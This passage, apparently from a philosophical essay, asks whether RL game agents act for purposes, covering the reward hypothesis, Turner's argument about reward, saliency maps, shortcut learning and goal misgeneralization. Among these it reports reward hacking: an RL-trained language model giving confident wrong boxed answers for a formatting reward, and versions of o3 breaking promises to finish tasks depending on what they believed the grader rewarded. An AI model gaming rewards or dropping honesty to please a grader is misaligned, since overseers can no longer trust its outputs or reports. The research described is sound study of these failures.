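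Ashton and Franklin's argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that intention requires deliberation, but habitual human actions usually meet the demand for a represented goal in a way that the agent's don't. A commuter who turns left towards her office every morning may do so on a day when the office is closed, but she can correct herself as soon as she remembers, and she once decided to work there. The philosopher Markus Schlosser, on whom Ashton and Franklin rely for the claim about habits, holds that a habitual action need not start from a conscious intention each time, but that the person must have formed a relevant one at some point. The Pac-Man agent never formed such an intention. It did not acquire its habit for a reason, and it cannot drop the habit for a reason.

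Ashton and Franklin's second proposal avoids the word "belief". It uses Duff's further suggestion that an agent intends the effects without which she would consider her action a failure. Many reinforcement learners estimate how much reward lies ahead, so one could look for outcomes that would fall short of their estimates. An agent that expects 8 points from going left and is caught there by a ghost ends up 50 points short. The agent therefore has its own standard of failure, not just the onlooker's. However, an agent that expected five pellets and found none would also be 50 points short. The shortfall shows that the move went badly but contains nothing about a ghost, so it can't make avoiding the ghost, as opposed to losing fewer points, the purpose of the turn.

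Ashton and Franklin allow that model-free agents may count as intentional, but only in conjunction with the environment in which they trained. This view is close to the etiological account, because it locates the link between turning left and staying uncaught in the training games, not in the agent. Someone who accepts it can still say that the agent turns left to avoid the ghost. But a listener who took this in the sense it has for a person would expect the agent to change course after learning elsewhere that capture is now rewarded, and the tabular Q-learner would still turn left at the junction.

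## The view that reward maximisation is the whole explanation

On the first three views, "to avoid the ghost" could be a true explanation of what the agent does, though they differ on what would make it true. On the fourth view, pellets and ghosts are only part of the onlooker's description, and the agent has no purpose beyond taking the action with the highest expected reward.

The case for this view is strongest where the familiar purposes fail to explain a move. When the last pellet is too far away to be worth the steps, the best policy is to walk into a ghost. Someone who explains the agent's moves by pellets and ghosts has to treat this as an exception or add a new purpose, such as giving up. Expected reward explains it without any addition, because the same comparison of values produced this move and all the earlier ones. The reward explanation also doesn't depend on the game's artwork.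 Suppose a programmer redrew the game so that the harmful things looked like pellets and the 10-point things looked like ghosts, and then trained a new agent that stores a separate value for every board. It would learn the same values for the corresponding boards, although an onlooker would describe its wants quite differently.

Engineers use explanations of this kind to make sense of odd behaviour. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models by reinforcement learning, describes a model that earns reward both for getting an answer right and for putting it in a box. If the problems are too hard for it, the model learns to produce confident, boxed answers that are wrong. This behaviour fits the explanation that the model can only earn the formatting reward, not the explanation that it is trying to solve the problem.

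### The reward hypothesis

According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the idea in its general form in 2004. His reward hypothesis is that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time.

Whether that is true depends on what one means by a goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, chose a precise meaning and worked out when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Because chance plays a part, the goal also has to rank lotteries over histories, such as an even chance of one game or another. They prove that a reward can express the goal if and only if the ranking meets five conditions:

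1. **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the ranking puts one above the other or counts them as equally good.
2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than the same coin flip between B and C, however the coin is weighted.
4. **Continuity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
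5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same step to the front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1. The factor depends only on that step, so the step can shrink the difference but can't reverse it.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they guarantee that some utility function $u$ represents the ranking. Bowling and his colleagues added the fifth, which makes it possible to build up $u$ one step at a time. If $t$ is a step and $h$ is the history that follows it, then

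$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

This is the return that a Pac-Man agent learns to predict, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step.

Some possible goals for Pac-Man do not meet the conditions. Suppose the designer wants the agent to turn opposite ways at two successive junctions. At the second junction, a right turn is then better than a left turn if the agent turned left at the first, and worse if it turned right. The first turn reverses the ranking, which violates the fifth condition. The designer can avoid this by making the reward depend on the previous turn as well.

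A limit on risk causes a different problem. Suppose the designer wants as many points as possible, provided that ghosts catch the agent in no more than 10 per cent of games. Plan A scores 100 points on average with a 10 per cent risk of capture. Plan B scores 200 points with a 20 per cent risk, so it exceeds the limit and ranks below A. Now suppose a fair coin decides before each game whether the agent follows the chosen plan or a safe one that scores 50 points with no risk. Mixed with the safe plan, A averages 75 points with a 5 per cent risk, and B averages 125 points with a 10 per cent risk. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the one with B ranks higher, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can fall outside the hypothesis.

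An absolute ban on risk violates continuity. If the goal is to avoid ghosts however many points that loses, a high-scoring game ranks above a safe, low-scoring one when it carries no chance of capture, and below it when it carries any chance at all. No probability of capture makes the two games equally good. A very large penalty for capture comes close to such a ban, but enough points would still outweigh it. No reward can therefore exactly express the purpose of avoiding ghosts, if that purpose is taken strictly.

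Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) include the reward hypothesis in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, although they admit that it hardly counts as a dogma. They worry that anyone who writes down a reward accepts all five conditions, perhaps without noticing. Completeness requires a common scale for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and a breakfast, and some philosophers deny that such things are comparable. Independence excludes some common attitudes to risk. Abel and colleagues want researchers to know what reward rules out and to consider other ways of describing goals, without asking them to abandon reward. These concerns matter less for Pac-Man, where a designer who awards 10 points for a pellet and subtracts 500 for a capture has already put the two on a common scale.

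The theorem gives the fourth view only limited support. It shows that someone who wants the agent to eat pellets and avoid capture, at a definite rate of exchange, can write that goal as a reward, but the goal is still about pellets and captures. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare reward to the form of a sentence and preferences over behaviour to its meaning. They argue that a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. Doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. "It moved left to maximise reward" therefore explains little until one adds what the reward was for, which in Pac-Man means mentioning pellets and ghosts. The theorem also establishes only which goals a reward can express, not whether an agent trained on the reward has acquired the goal.

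### What a Q-value leaves out

The agent's stored values give the view better support. Suppose its Q-value for going left is 10, with no discounting or step penalty. The 10 may stand for a certain 10-point pellet, an even chance of a 20-point fruit, or six pellets together with a one-in-ten chance of being captured and losing 500 points, since 60 − 50 = 10. An onlooker who thinks the agent is after a pellet and one who thinks it is after fruit can both cite this value as evidence.

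In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) use this ambiguity to prove that when several policies are equally good, no post-hoc explanation can reliably recover the intended outcome of a conventionally trained agent. They wanted to explain an action by the future states on which the agent's estimate of the action's value depends. In the game they use for the proof, the agent first goes up or down and then makes one more move. On either branch, one final move earns 2 and the other earns 1. The agent can therefore earn 2 by either route, so knowing only that the starting position is worth 2 isn't enough to tell which route it will take. They add that training a second program on other agents with similar Q-values wouldn't help, because similar values can come from different futures.

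Their remedy is to collect the missing information during training, in a second table that they call a belief map. For each action in each state, the map estimates how often the agent will later pass through every other combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it also updates the map:

$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s,a)\right].$$

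Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ records one visit to the present state and action, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state $s'$. The rule is Q-learning with a count of visits in place of the reward. If both tables start at zero and $R(x,b)$ is the reward for action $b$ in state $x$, then throughout training

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{x,b} \mathbf{H}(s,a)[x,b]\; R(x,b).$$

The equation holds at the start because both sides are zero. Every update preserves it because the two tables mix old and new information in the same proportions. In the example of the two 10s, the Q-values are equal but the maps differ. The map for the certain pellet contains one expected visit to a 10-point pellet (1 × 10 = 10), while the map for the fruit contains half an expected visit to a 20-point fruit (0.5 × 20 = 10).

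Yau and colleagues tried the method on three standard tasks. In blackjack, one agent had learned from a small, fixed set of past hands and stopped drawing cards too early. Its map showed that its values were based on an overestimate of the chance of going over 21. Recording that agent's games would show what happens when it plays, which can differ from the outcomes that shaped its values. In a game where a taxi fetches and delivers a passenger, the maps for the two best actions showed different routes of equal value, the same ambiguity as in the proof.

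The proof shows only that an intended outcome cannot be recovered after training from the values alone. Someone who also has the game can run the agent, and if its estimates are accurate, the games it plays will show what its values stand for. A network trained on pixels may also keep information about fruit or ghosts in its internal activations, even though it outputs only values. Distributional reinforcement learning, which Abel and Ho mention as an alternative way of representing value, estimates the whole spread of possible returns instead of their average. An agent trained this way could distinguish a certain 10 points from an even chance of 20 or nothing, but not a 10-point pellet from anything else worth 10 points.

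The belief map's guarantee of consistency doesn't cover networks, because they normally start with random weights, and Yau and colleagues warn that the method could then attribute the wrong intention. The map also includes everything the agent is likely to pass through, whether or not it matters, such as an empty square on the way to the pellet. And the agent doesn't use the map to choose its moves, so someone who thinks a purpose requires a represented goal won't accept the map as evidence of a purpose.

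For the etiological account, though, the map is close to ideal evidence, because it summarises the experience behind each value. It also shows a weakness in the argument from what the agent stores. If a value of 10 came from fruit in training, the fact that the agent kept only the total is no reason to leave fruit out of an explanation of why the value is 10.

### Maximising reward as a purpose

"It maximises reward" is also a teleological explanation, because it means that the agent acts for the sake of a result, more reward. Sutton doesn't seem to think that this explanation works without an observer. *Rich Sutton - The Definition of Intelligence*, a page of notes on one of his essays, reports that he adopts Dennett's idea that a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. By that standard, the goal of maximising reward is as much a part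 of the observer's description as the goal of eating pellets.

The view also owes some of its appeal to an ambiguity in "the action with the highest expected reward". The phrase may mean the action with the highest stored estimate. In that sense the explanation covers every move of a fully trained Q-learner, including the foolish ones, but it is a causal explanation and would apply equally to an agent whose table someone had filled with random numbers. The phrase may instead mean the action that would in fact bring the most reward on average. In that sense the explanation describes a purpose, but it has exceptions. For example, the Berkeley agent that stores a value for every board loses nearly every game on a slightly larger maze, so it is not maximising reward there. The defender of the view needs an explanation that gives a purpose and has no exceptions, and neither meaning provides one.

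One could reply that the agent is trying to maximise reward and failing, as a player can try to avoid ghosts and fail. In a textbook passage that Abel and colleagues quote, Sutton and Andrew Barto likewise describe an agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". But if an agent can try and fail, then the walk into the ghost no longer refutes "it tries to avoid ghosts" by itself, and the fourth view loses its main advantage.

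### Whether trained agents pursue reward

Researchers expect reward both to provide the signals that update the agent and to be what the agent tries to achieve, as de Font Reaulx points out in a set of slides. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward generally does only the first. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He doesn't expect training to produce such agents by default.

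Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which make actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed them. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. In his phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, it still has no reason to press the button itself, because training strengthened no computations about the button.

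Training selects agents for getting a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean it should produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for anything that goes with reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that care about this above all.

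The essay drew several replies. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world would do better by choosing whatever it expected to bring reward than by trying to complete the task. Whenever the two called for different actions, the reward-focused policy would score higher, so training would come to favour it. He also thought that people, who want many things besides reward, were weak evidence against this, because human brains do much more than search for policies that earn reward. Steven Byrnes, who studies learning in brains and machines, took a middle position. In the first examples an agent meets, reward usually comes with completing the task, so the agent might come to want either or both. He claimed only that the agent *won't necessarily* try to maximise reward. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict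 how reward would change could also predict the reward itself, and would sensibly pursue it.

Evidence from language models suggests that reward maximisation explains some agents' behaviour better than others'. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained some copies of each version on invented documents in which the grader (the automated process that scores the model's outputs) rewarded finishing the task above all, and others on documents in which it rewarded honesty. They then put each copy in a situation where it could finish its task only by breaking a promise. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after the first set of documents and 9 per cent after the second. For an earlier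 version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, which is roughly what Christiano predicted for agents that understand their situation.

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader or the reward and its beliefs about them guide its behaviour. They note that a model can reliably earn high reward without doing so. The Pac-Man learners have no beliefs about a grader, so the replies to Turner that rely on such beliefs don't apply to them. Turner's essay doesn't strictly cover them either, because Q-learning isn't a policy-gradient method and the numbers a Q-learner stores are estimates of reward.

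One can still apply Turner's test to a trained agent that has learned to head for pellets wherever they appear. Suppose that learning is switched off, and the agent can go one way for a pellet that now earns nothing or the other way for a bare square that now earns 10 points. It goes for the pellet, because only pellets had high values in training, so it is not a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. If learning were switched back on, a learner able to recognise the square would eventually prefer it. As with the intention to avoid capture, "it maximises reward" describes the agent together with its training better than it describes the finished policy. The description fits the Stanford search agent best, because that agent simulates future positions and picks its move by their scores.

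### Purposes that reward pays for directly

Even if the agent doesn't pursue reward, one might trust some purposes more than others because of how they connect to reward. Eating pellets earns points directly, while staying near a corner earns none but may help if the corner holds a power pellet that the agent can eat when ghosts close in.

Evidence for the direct purpose is easier to get, because anyone can read in the program that eating a pellet brings 10 points in every maze. To show that the agent stays near the corner for safety, one has to show that staying there raised its later rewards and that it keeps the habit for that reason and not, for example, because it found more pellets there. This habit also depends on more of the agent's estimates, because the benefit has to pass back through the values of all the moves in between. If someone moved the power pellet, the habit would no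 longer serve its purpose, but eating a pellet would still bring 10 points.

An action can keep its immediate purpose while also serving a further one, as the heart's pumping does. Under the definition of intention that Ward and colleagues propose, an agent that intends a final outcome also intends the intermediate outcomes that are useful for reaching it. Similarly, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes a bacterium's movement in response to chemicals and its temperature regulation as instrumental goals, which serve a terminal goal that operates across generations.

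Designers can also start rewarding a helping purpose directly without changing the best way to play. They often add small rewards for intermediate steps, which is called reward shaping. Abel and Ho describe a classic result that, for this to be safe, the extra reward must be a difference of potentials, where a potential is a number assigned to each state. Suppose every square near the corner has a potential of 5, every other square has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. An agent that starts elsewhere then gains 5 points each time it enters the corner area and loses 5 each time it leaves or the game ends there. The extra points always cancel out by the end of the game, so the same policies remain best. Without the deduction, the agent could step in and out forever, gaining 5 points every two steps. With it, entering the area still earns points directly but is no more worthwhile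 than before. Whether something is rewarded directly is therefore a poor guide to whether it is one of the agent's purposes.

An agent trained on the arcade score alone benefits from avoiding ghosts only because it can then collect more points later, whereas an agent trained with the Danish course's penalty is also rewarded directly for avoiding them. Both may turn left at the same junction, and it would be strange if only the second could do so to avoid the ghost. Nor does an agent always pursue what it is directly rewarded for. The CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level even when the coin that earned the reward was somewhere else.

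## Whether trained agents track ghosts, pellets and goals

In the levels where the CoinRun agent trained, running to the end and going for the coin produced the same behaviour, so researchers could tell them apart only by moving the coin. Such a change is an intervention, a deliberate alteration of the game to test whether the agent's behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. Interventions can show whether an agent that seems to avoid ghosts is responding to the ghosts or to a shortcut, a cue that was correlated with success in training. They can also test the complaint that an agent has no concept of the rules, but people mean several things by this, and each needs its own experiment.

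### Heat maps and what they miss

Many researchers have used saliency maps to try to see what an agent responds to. A saliency map is a heat map laid over the screen that shows which pixels most affect the network's output. To make one kind, a program blurs a small patch of the screen, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. If the map highlights the patch with the ghost just before Pac-Man turns away, it shows that the patch affected the output, but it doesn't establish that the agent saw the ghost and fled.

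Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how often researchers had tested claims based on saliency maps. They collected 46 such claims from 11 papers. In 40 cases the researchers had used the map to explain what the agent was doing, but only 3 of the 46 claims came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were hardly testable. For example, it is hard to say what observation could disprove the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

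Blurring pixels also produces a screen that the game could never show, so the network's response may reveal little about normal play. Atrey and colleagues therefore changed the state of the game and let the program draw the new screen. They used ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which an experimenter can move any object. Even with ToyBox, an experimenter has to avoid what they call a fat-hand intervention, which changes more than intended. For example, moving Pac-Man away from a ghost also changes which pellets are near him.

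Atrey and colleagues first tested Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. People often say that trained agents aim for a tunnel through the bricks, and one agent's heat map did light up over the tunnel. The researchers shifted all the bricks sideways, and the tunnel with them. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlighting should have moved too, but it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore it. The highlighting therefore depended on where the tunnel was. This means the heat map is not good evidence that the agent aims for tunnels, but the agent may still aim for them, since the test did not record where it sent the ball.

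The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game much like Pac-Man, in which the player must travel along every passage while avoiding enemies. The score displayed on the screen was often as bright on the heat map as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score by fixing it at one value, resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, or making it count down from 3,000. None of this changed the maze, the enemies or the points the agent could earn. Yet the agent earned less under the altered displays, by varying amounts, usually because it died sooner.

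One explanation they propose is that Amidar runs the same way every time, so the score indicates how far the game has progressed, and the agent had learned which moves go with which scores. If so, some of its dodges were more like the replayed recording in Ms. Pac-Man than responses to an enemy. An unfamiliar-looking screen may also have caused part of the loss, particularly when the score started at 3,000. The score stayed about as bright on the heat maps as before, however badly the agent played, so the maps did not reveal any of this.

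The last test examined almost the same explanation as the one for the left turn. Enemies seemed to be highlighted more as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoided them. Across 1,000 frames, however, one enemy's highlighting increased slightly with distance, another's decreased, and the other three showed no reliable trend. When Atrey and colleagues then moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations between distance and highlighting ranged from −0.06 to 0.04, and none of the five was distinguishable from zero.

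The heat map is therefore not good evidence that the agent "turned to avoid the enemy", though that explanation could still be true. The experiment measured how bright the enemy was on the map, not whether the agent turned away when the enemy moved closer. It left open whether anything in the network represented enemies across situations. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

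### Games made easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, measured how well agents play after a game is changed. Because the source code of the Atari games isn't public, they changed values in the console's memory while a game was running. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 200 variations. Most are meant to make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, since a harder game would lower anyone's score.

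Agents were tested on 17 games and 32 variations. (The paper gives the number of variations as 30 in one place, but its full list has 32.) The agents had trained only on the original games, most of them for 200 million frames, and did not learn during the test. For comparison, 128 people recruited online each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played one variation for 15 minutes.

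The table gives typical scores before and after four of the changes. MDQN and i-DQN are later versions of DQN, while PPO and IMPALA train a policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values. In Pong the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and the maximum is 21.

| Player | Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | Pong, opponent often still | Freeway, cars stopped | Kangaroo, dangers removed |
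|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,232 → 602 | 19 → −15 | 27 → 0 | 9,669 → 19 |
| MDQN | 3,961 → 1,412 | 20 → −16 | 34 → 0.4 | 13,588 → 81 |
| i-DQN | 3,667 → 328 | 19 → −18 | 33 → 0 | 14,269 → 15 |
| PPO | 7,225 → 357 | 18 → −15 | 31 → 8 | 13,525 → 0 |
| IMPALA | 3,652 → 631 | 9 → 6 | 33 → 35 | 6,244 → 0 |
| People | 997 → 674 | −15 → −12 | 18 → 36 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Random moves | 244 → 202 | −21 → −21 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 |

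The most striking case is Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When the cars were stopped, crossing became trivial. People doubled their score, but DQN and i-DQN no longer got a single chicken across. These agents had not learned that a stationary car in another lane is harmless, although an onlooker watching the normal game would naturally say that they wait in order to avoid the cars.

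Every type of agent lost points across the whole set of variations, but some lost far more than others. IMPALA stayed above expert human level on average, but its performance fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. SCoBots, which choose moves by applying decision trees to a list of the objects on the screen, lost the least, about 20 per cent overall. People improved in 13 of the 15 games, did slightly worse in one, and did clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man.

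The comparison isn't quite fair to the agents. People always played the original first, so they had more practice by the time they reached the variation, and they could keep learning for another 15 minutes, while the agents could not. Some changes also removed the agents' usual source of points. In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey but also earns points by punching the monkeys that attack her. Blüml and colleagues note that agents put fighting before the rescue. Without monkeys, an agent that had learned to fight had little left to do, whereas people went and rescued the joey.

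A sudden fall in score shows that an agent cannot apply what it learned to the new case, but it doesn't show what the agent relied on before. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts, but most of their results would look the same if an agent had responded to the right objects and then failed because the screen was unfamiliar.

### The Pong shortcut

The evidence for a shortcut is much better in Pong, where an agent can learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The opponent's program moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Heat maps don't reveal this shortcut, because they light up over the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of an agent that watches the ball.

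Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent, but left the ball fully visible and its behaviour unchanged. Agents that had been winning by 18 to 20 points now lost by 15 to 18. The change removed the one cue needed for the shortcut, and the agents failed as we would expect if they relied on it. Unfamiliarity is therefore a less likely explanation here than in Kangaroo.

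IMPALA still won the altered game, by 6 points instead of 9, so training on Pong doesn't always produce the shortcut. PPO doesn't always produce it either, since two PPO agents given processed images in which the program had picked out the objects still won the altered game by about 12 points.

Suppose one of the losing agents moves its paddle up during an ordinary game and returns the ball. "It moved up to return the ball" may still be correct on the etiological account, since training preserved the habit because it returned balls, but "It moved up because it saw the ball coming" is probably false. Someone who heard only the first explanation would very likely assume the second, and would then wrongly predict what happens when the opponent stands still.

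### A different maze for Ms. Pac-Man

The new maze in Ms. Pac-Man is the closest of these tests to the original question. With the score from random moves subtracted, the five agents in the table lost 67 to 98 per cent of their score there, while people lost 37 per cent. In another maze, i-DQN scored 176, slightly below the 188 that random moves earned. These results support the complaint that such agents cannot apply what they have learned to a new case.

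The human result is less impressive than it looks. The group was small, with at least eight people per game, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for their two scores (518 to 1,492 and 305 to 1,206) overlap heavily. Blüml and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have lowered the second score, or that people had learned safe routes that didn't exist in the new maze, which would also be a shortcut. The people were beginners, too. In the new maze, DQN and IMPALA scored almost as much as they did and MDQN scored twice as much, but the agents lost more of their skill than the people did when the maze changed.

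The scores also don't show how the agents failed. An agent could turn away from every ghost it met and still score badly because it kept getting stuck in corners where the old maze had passages. One would have to record the agent's moves when a ghost was near to find out whether it still avoided ghosts in the new maze.

Some other agents received the objects already separated from the rest of the screen. Their scores still fell in an unfamiliar maze, from 3,620–6,211 to 90–548, so representing ghosts is not enough to play well there. These agents should have coped better if the main obstacle were that pixel networks don't represent ghosts. But their input formats remove some or all of the background, possibly including the walls. Without the walls, an agent might have been unable to tell that the maze was different.

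### Running past the coin

The agents in CoinRun made a different kind of mistake. They played the altered game competently but went to the wrong place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained them in levels where the coin, the only source of reward, always lay next to a wall at the right end. A program generated new levels throughout, so the agents couldn't succeed by memorising routes and had to learn to handle obstacles and enemies wherever these appeared. When the coin was somewhere else, the agents still jumped and dodged well, but they generally went past the coin.

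The score alone can fail to show whether an agent is tracking an object. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment with the same game, a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent, included to show how often one might hit the coin just in passing, collected it in 55.50 per cent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at surviving monsters and lava. Similarly, a Pac-Man agent that wandered through every corridor would eat many pellets without heading for any.

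The agents could have learned to go for the coin. When Langosco and colleagues put it in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, far fewer agents ignored it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. The original training had given the agents no reason to prefer the coin to the right-hand end, as in the frog's case. An intervention showed which one they had learned to pursue.

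Describing the agents' goal as "the right-hand end" was still too imprecise, because they might have been heading for the wall there or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and all 114 times an agent reached it, the agent kept going right, through the wall.

Each agent also had a second output, called the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference in 950 images. The estimates, the moves and the reward therefore each suggested a different goal. Someone who inferred the agent's purpose from its estimates of reward would have concluded that its purpose was to reach the wall. A Q-learner that has finished training cannot have this mismatch between estimates and moves, because it uses the estimates to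 choose its moves.

Agents in other games pursued other substitutes for the intended goal. Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner still went to that corner after the cheese had moved. An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 per cent of 102 trials. In another game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Agents trained where keys were scarce went out of their way to collect every key when keys were plentiful, although half were useless. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it had.

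These agents could cope with unseen levels, so the complaint that an agent cannot apply what it has learned to new cases doesn't fit them. They carried over the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues checked whether such behaviour still counts as goal-directed by applying Orseau's comparison of agents and devices to simulated behaviour in a small grid. The probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a policy that went to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a policy that had only memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

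### Detectors inside a CoinRun network

An agent can run past a coin even if part of its network detects coins. Another team of researchers examined a different network, trained on an earlier version of CoinRun in which the coin also lay at the end of the level. They found patterns of activity in one layer that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws, which the player has to jump over. They edited the network's weights by hand to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, the share lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while losses to enemies barely changed.

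That result comes closer than any heat map to the evidence needed to say "it jumped to avoid the buzzsaw". Part of the network responded to buzzsaws in many different levels, and when the researchers disabled it, the agent often failed to avoid buzzsaws it would otherwise have avoided. The edited network must still have had other ways of detecting them, because the unedited agent lost 32 per cent of levels to buzzsaws when the researchers made them invisible. The network's detectors also made mistakes. They once misclassified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin, and the network's estimate of its chance of success briefly rose from 95 to 98 per cent.

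The two teams studied different networks, so the agents that ran past the coin may not have had the same detectors. But a CoinRun agent might plausibly track hazards and not coins, because hazards turned up in different places from level to level and the agent had to find them to survive, while it could reach the coin without looking for it. When the second team trained a network on only 100 levels, its patterns were much harder to interpret and often focused on irrelevant background objects.

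By the same reasoning, what a Pac-Man agent tracks should depend on what varied in its training. In a single maze, the pellets always start in the same places, so an agent can learn a good route without tracking them. An agent is more likely to need something like a ghost detector if the ghosts move unpredictably than if they repeat their movements exactly.

### Planning in a model-free agent

A model-free agent might learn to predict what follows from its actions without being trained to, if such predictions help it earn reward. The complaint that it cannot make them is therefore not true by definition, although it seems to be. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found good evidence that one agent had learned to make such predictions.

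Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a grid of 64 squares. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent's network has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers, and it updates this memory three times before every move. Earlier work had shown that such agents solve more puzzles if they have to stand still for a few steps first, which could mean that they use the time to plan. A complicated set of learned habits might have the same effect, so Bush and colleagues looked for the plans themselves.

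They guessed that the agent might record two facts about each square: from which direction, if any, it will next step onto the square, and in which direction, if any, it will next push a box off it. To look for these records they trained probes. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from a network's activations. For each possible answer $k$ (up, down, left, right or never), it has a list of weights $w_k$, and it computes a score from the square's activations $g$:

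$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g.$$

Each probe predicts the answer with the highest score. The probes predicted the agent's later moves far better than similar probes that were given only the board. A probe with just 160 weights could hardly have computed the solution to the puzzle by itself, so most of the information must have been in the network already.

Together, the readings for all the squares form a map of routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw the network extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at once. In some puzzles it first laid out an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the maps became better predictors of its later actions.

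A map that predicts the agent's moves might still play no part in producing them. The language-model agent that Arghal and colleagues studied is a warning here, because changing the activations behind its reconstructed map did not change its choices. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the Sokoban agent's plans. To make the network represent answer $k$ at a square, they added the probe's own weights to the activations there:

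$$g' = g + w_k.$$

For example, suppose a square has two activations instead of 32, $g = (2, 1)$, and the weights are (1.5, 0) for "left" and (0, 2) for "never". The scores are then 3 and 2, so the probe reads "left". Adding the weights for "never" to $g$ gives $g' = (2, 3)$. The scores become 3 and 6, so the probe reads "never".

Bush and colleagues did this in 400 puzzles that offered a short route and a longer one. In half of them the agent chose its own path, and in the other half it chose the path along which to push a box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They wrote "never" on the squares of that route and the appropriate direction at the start of the longer one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the longer route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

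| Layer edited | Agent's own route: probe weights | Agent's own route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights diverted the agent in up to a third of cases, though their success varied widely from one set to another, so simply disturbing the network is sometimes enough. The probe's weights diverted the agent much more reliably. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the edits also seemed to change the rest of the plan, with the remaining squares of the longer route appearing on the map. The agent had evidently been using its representations of its future moves.

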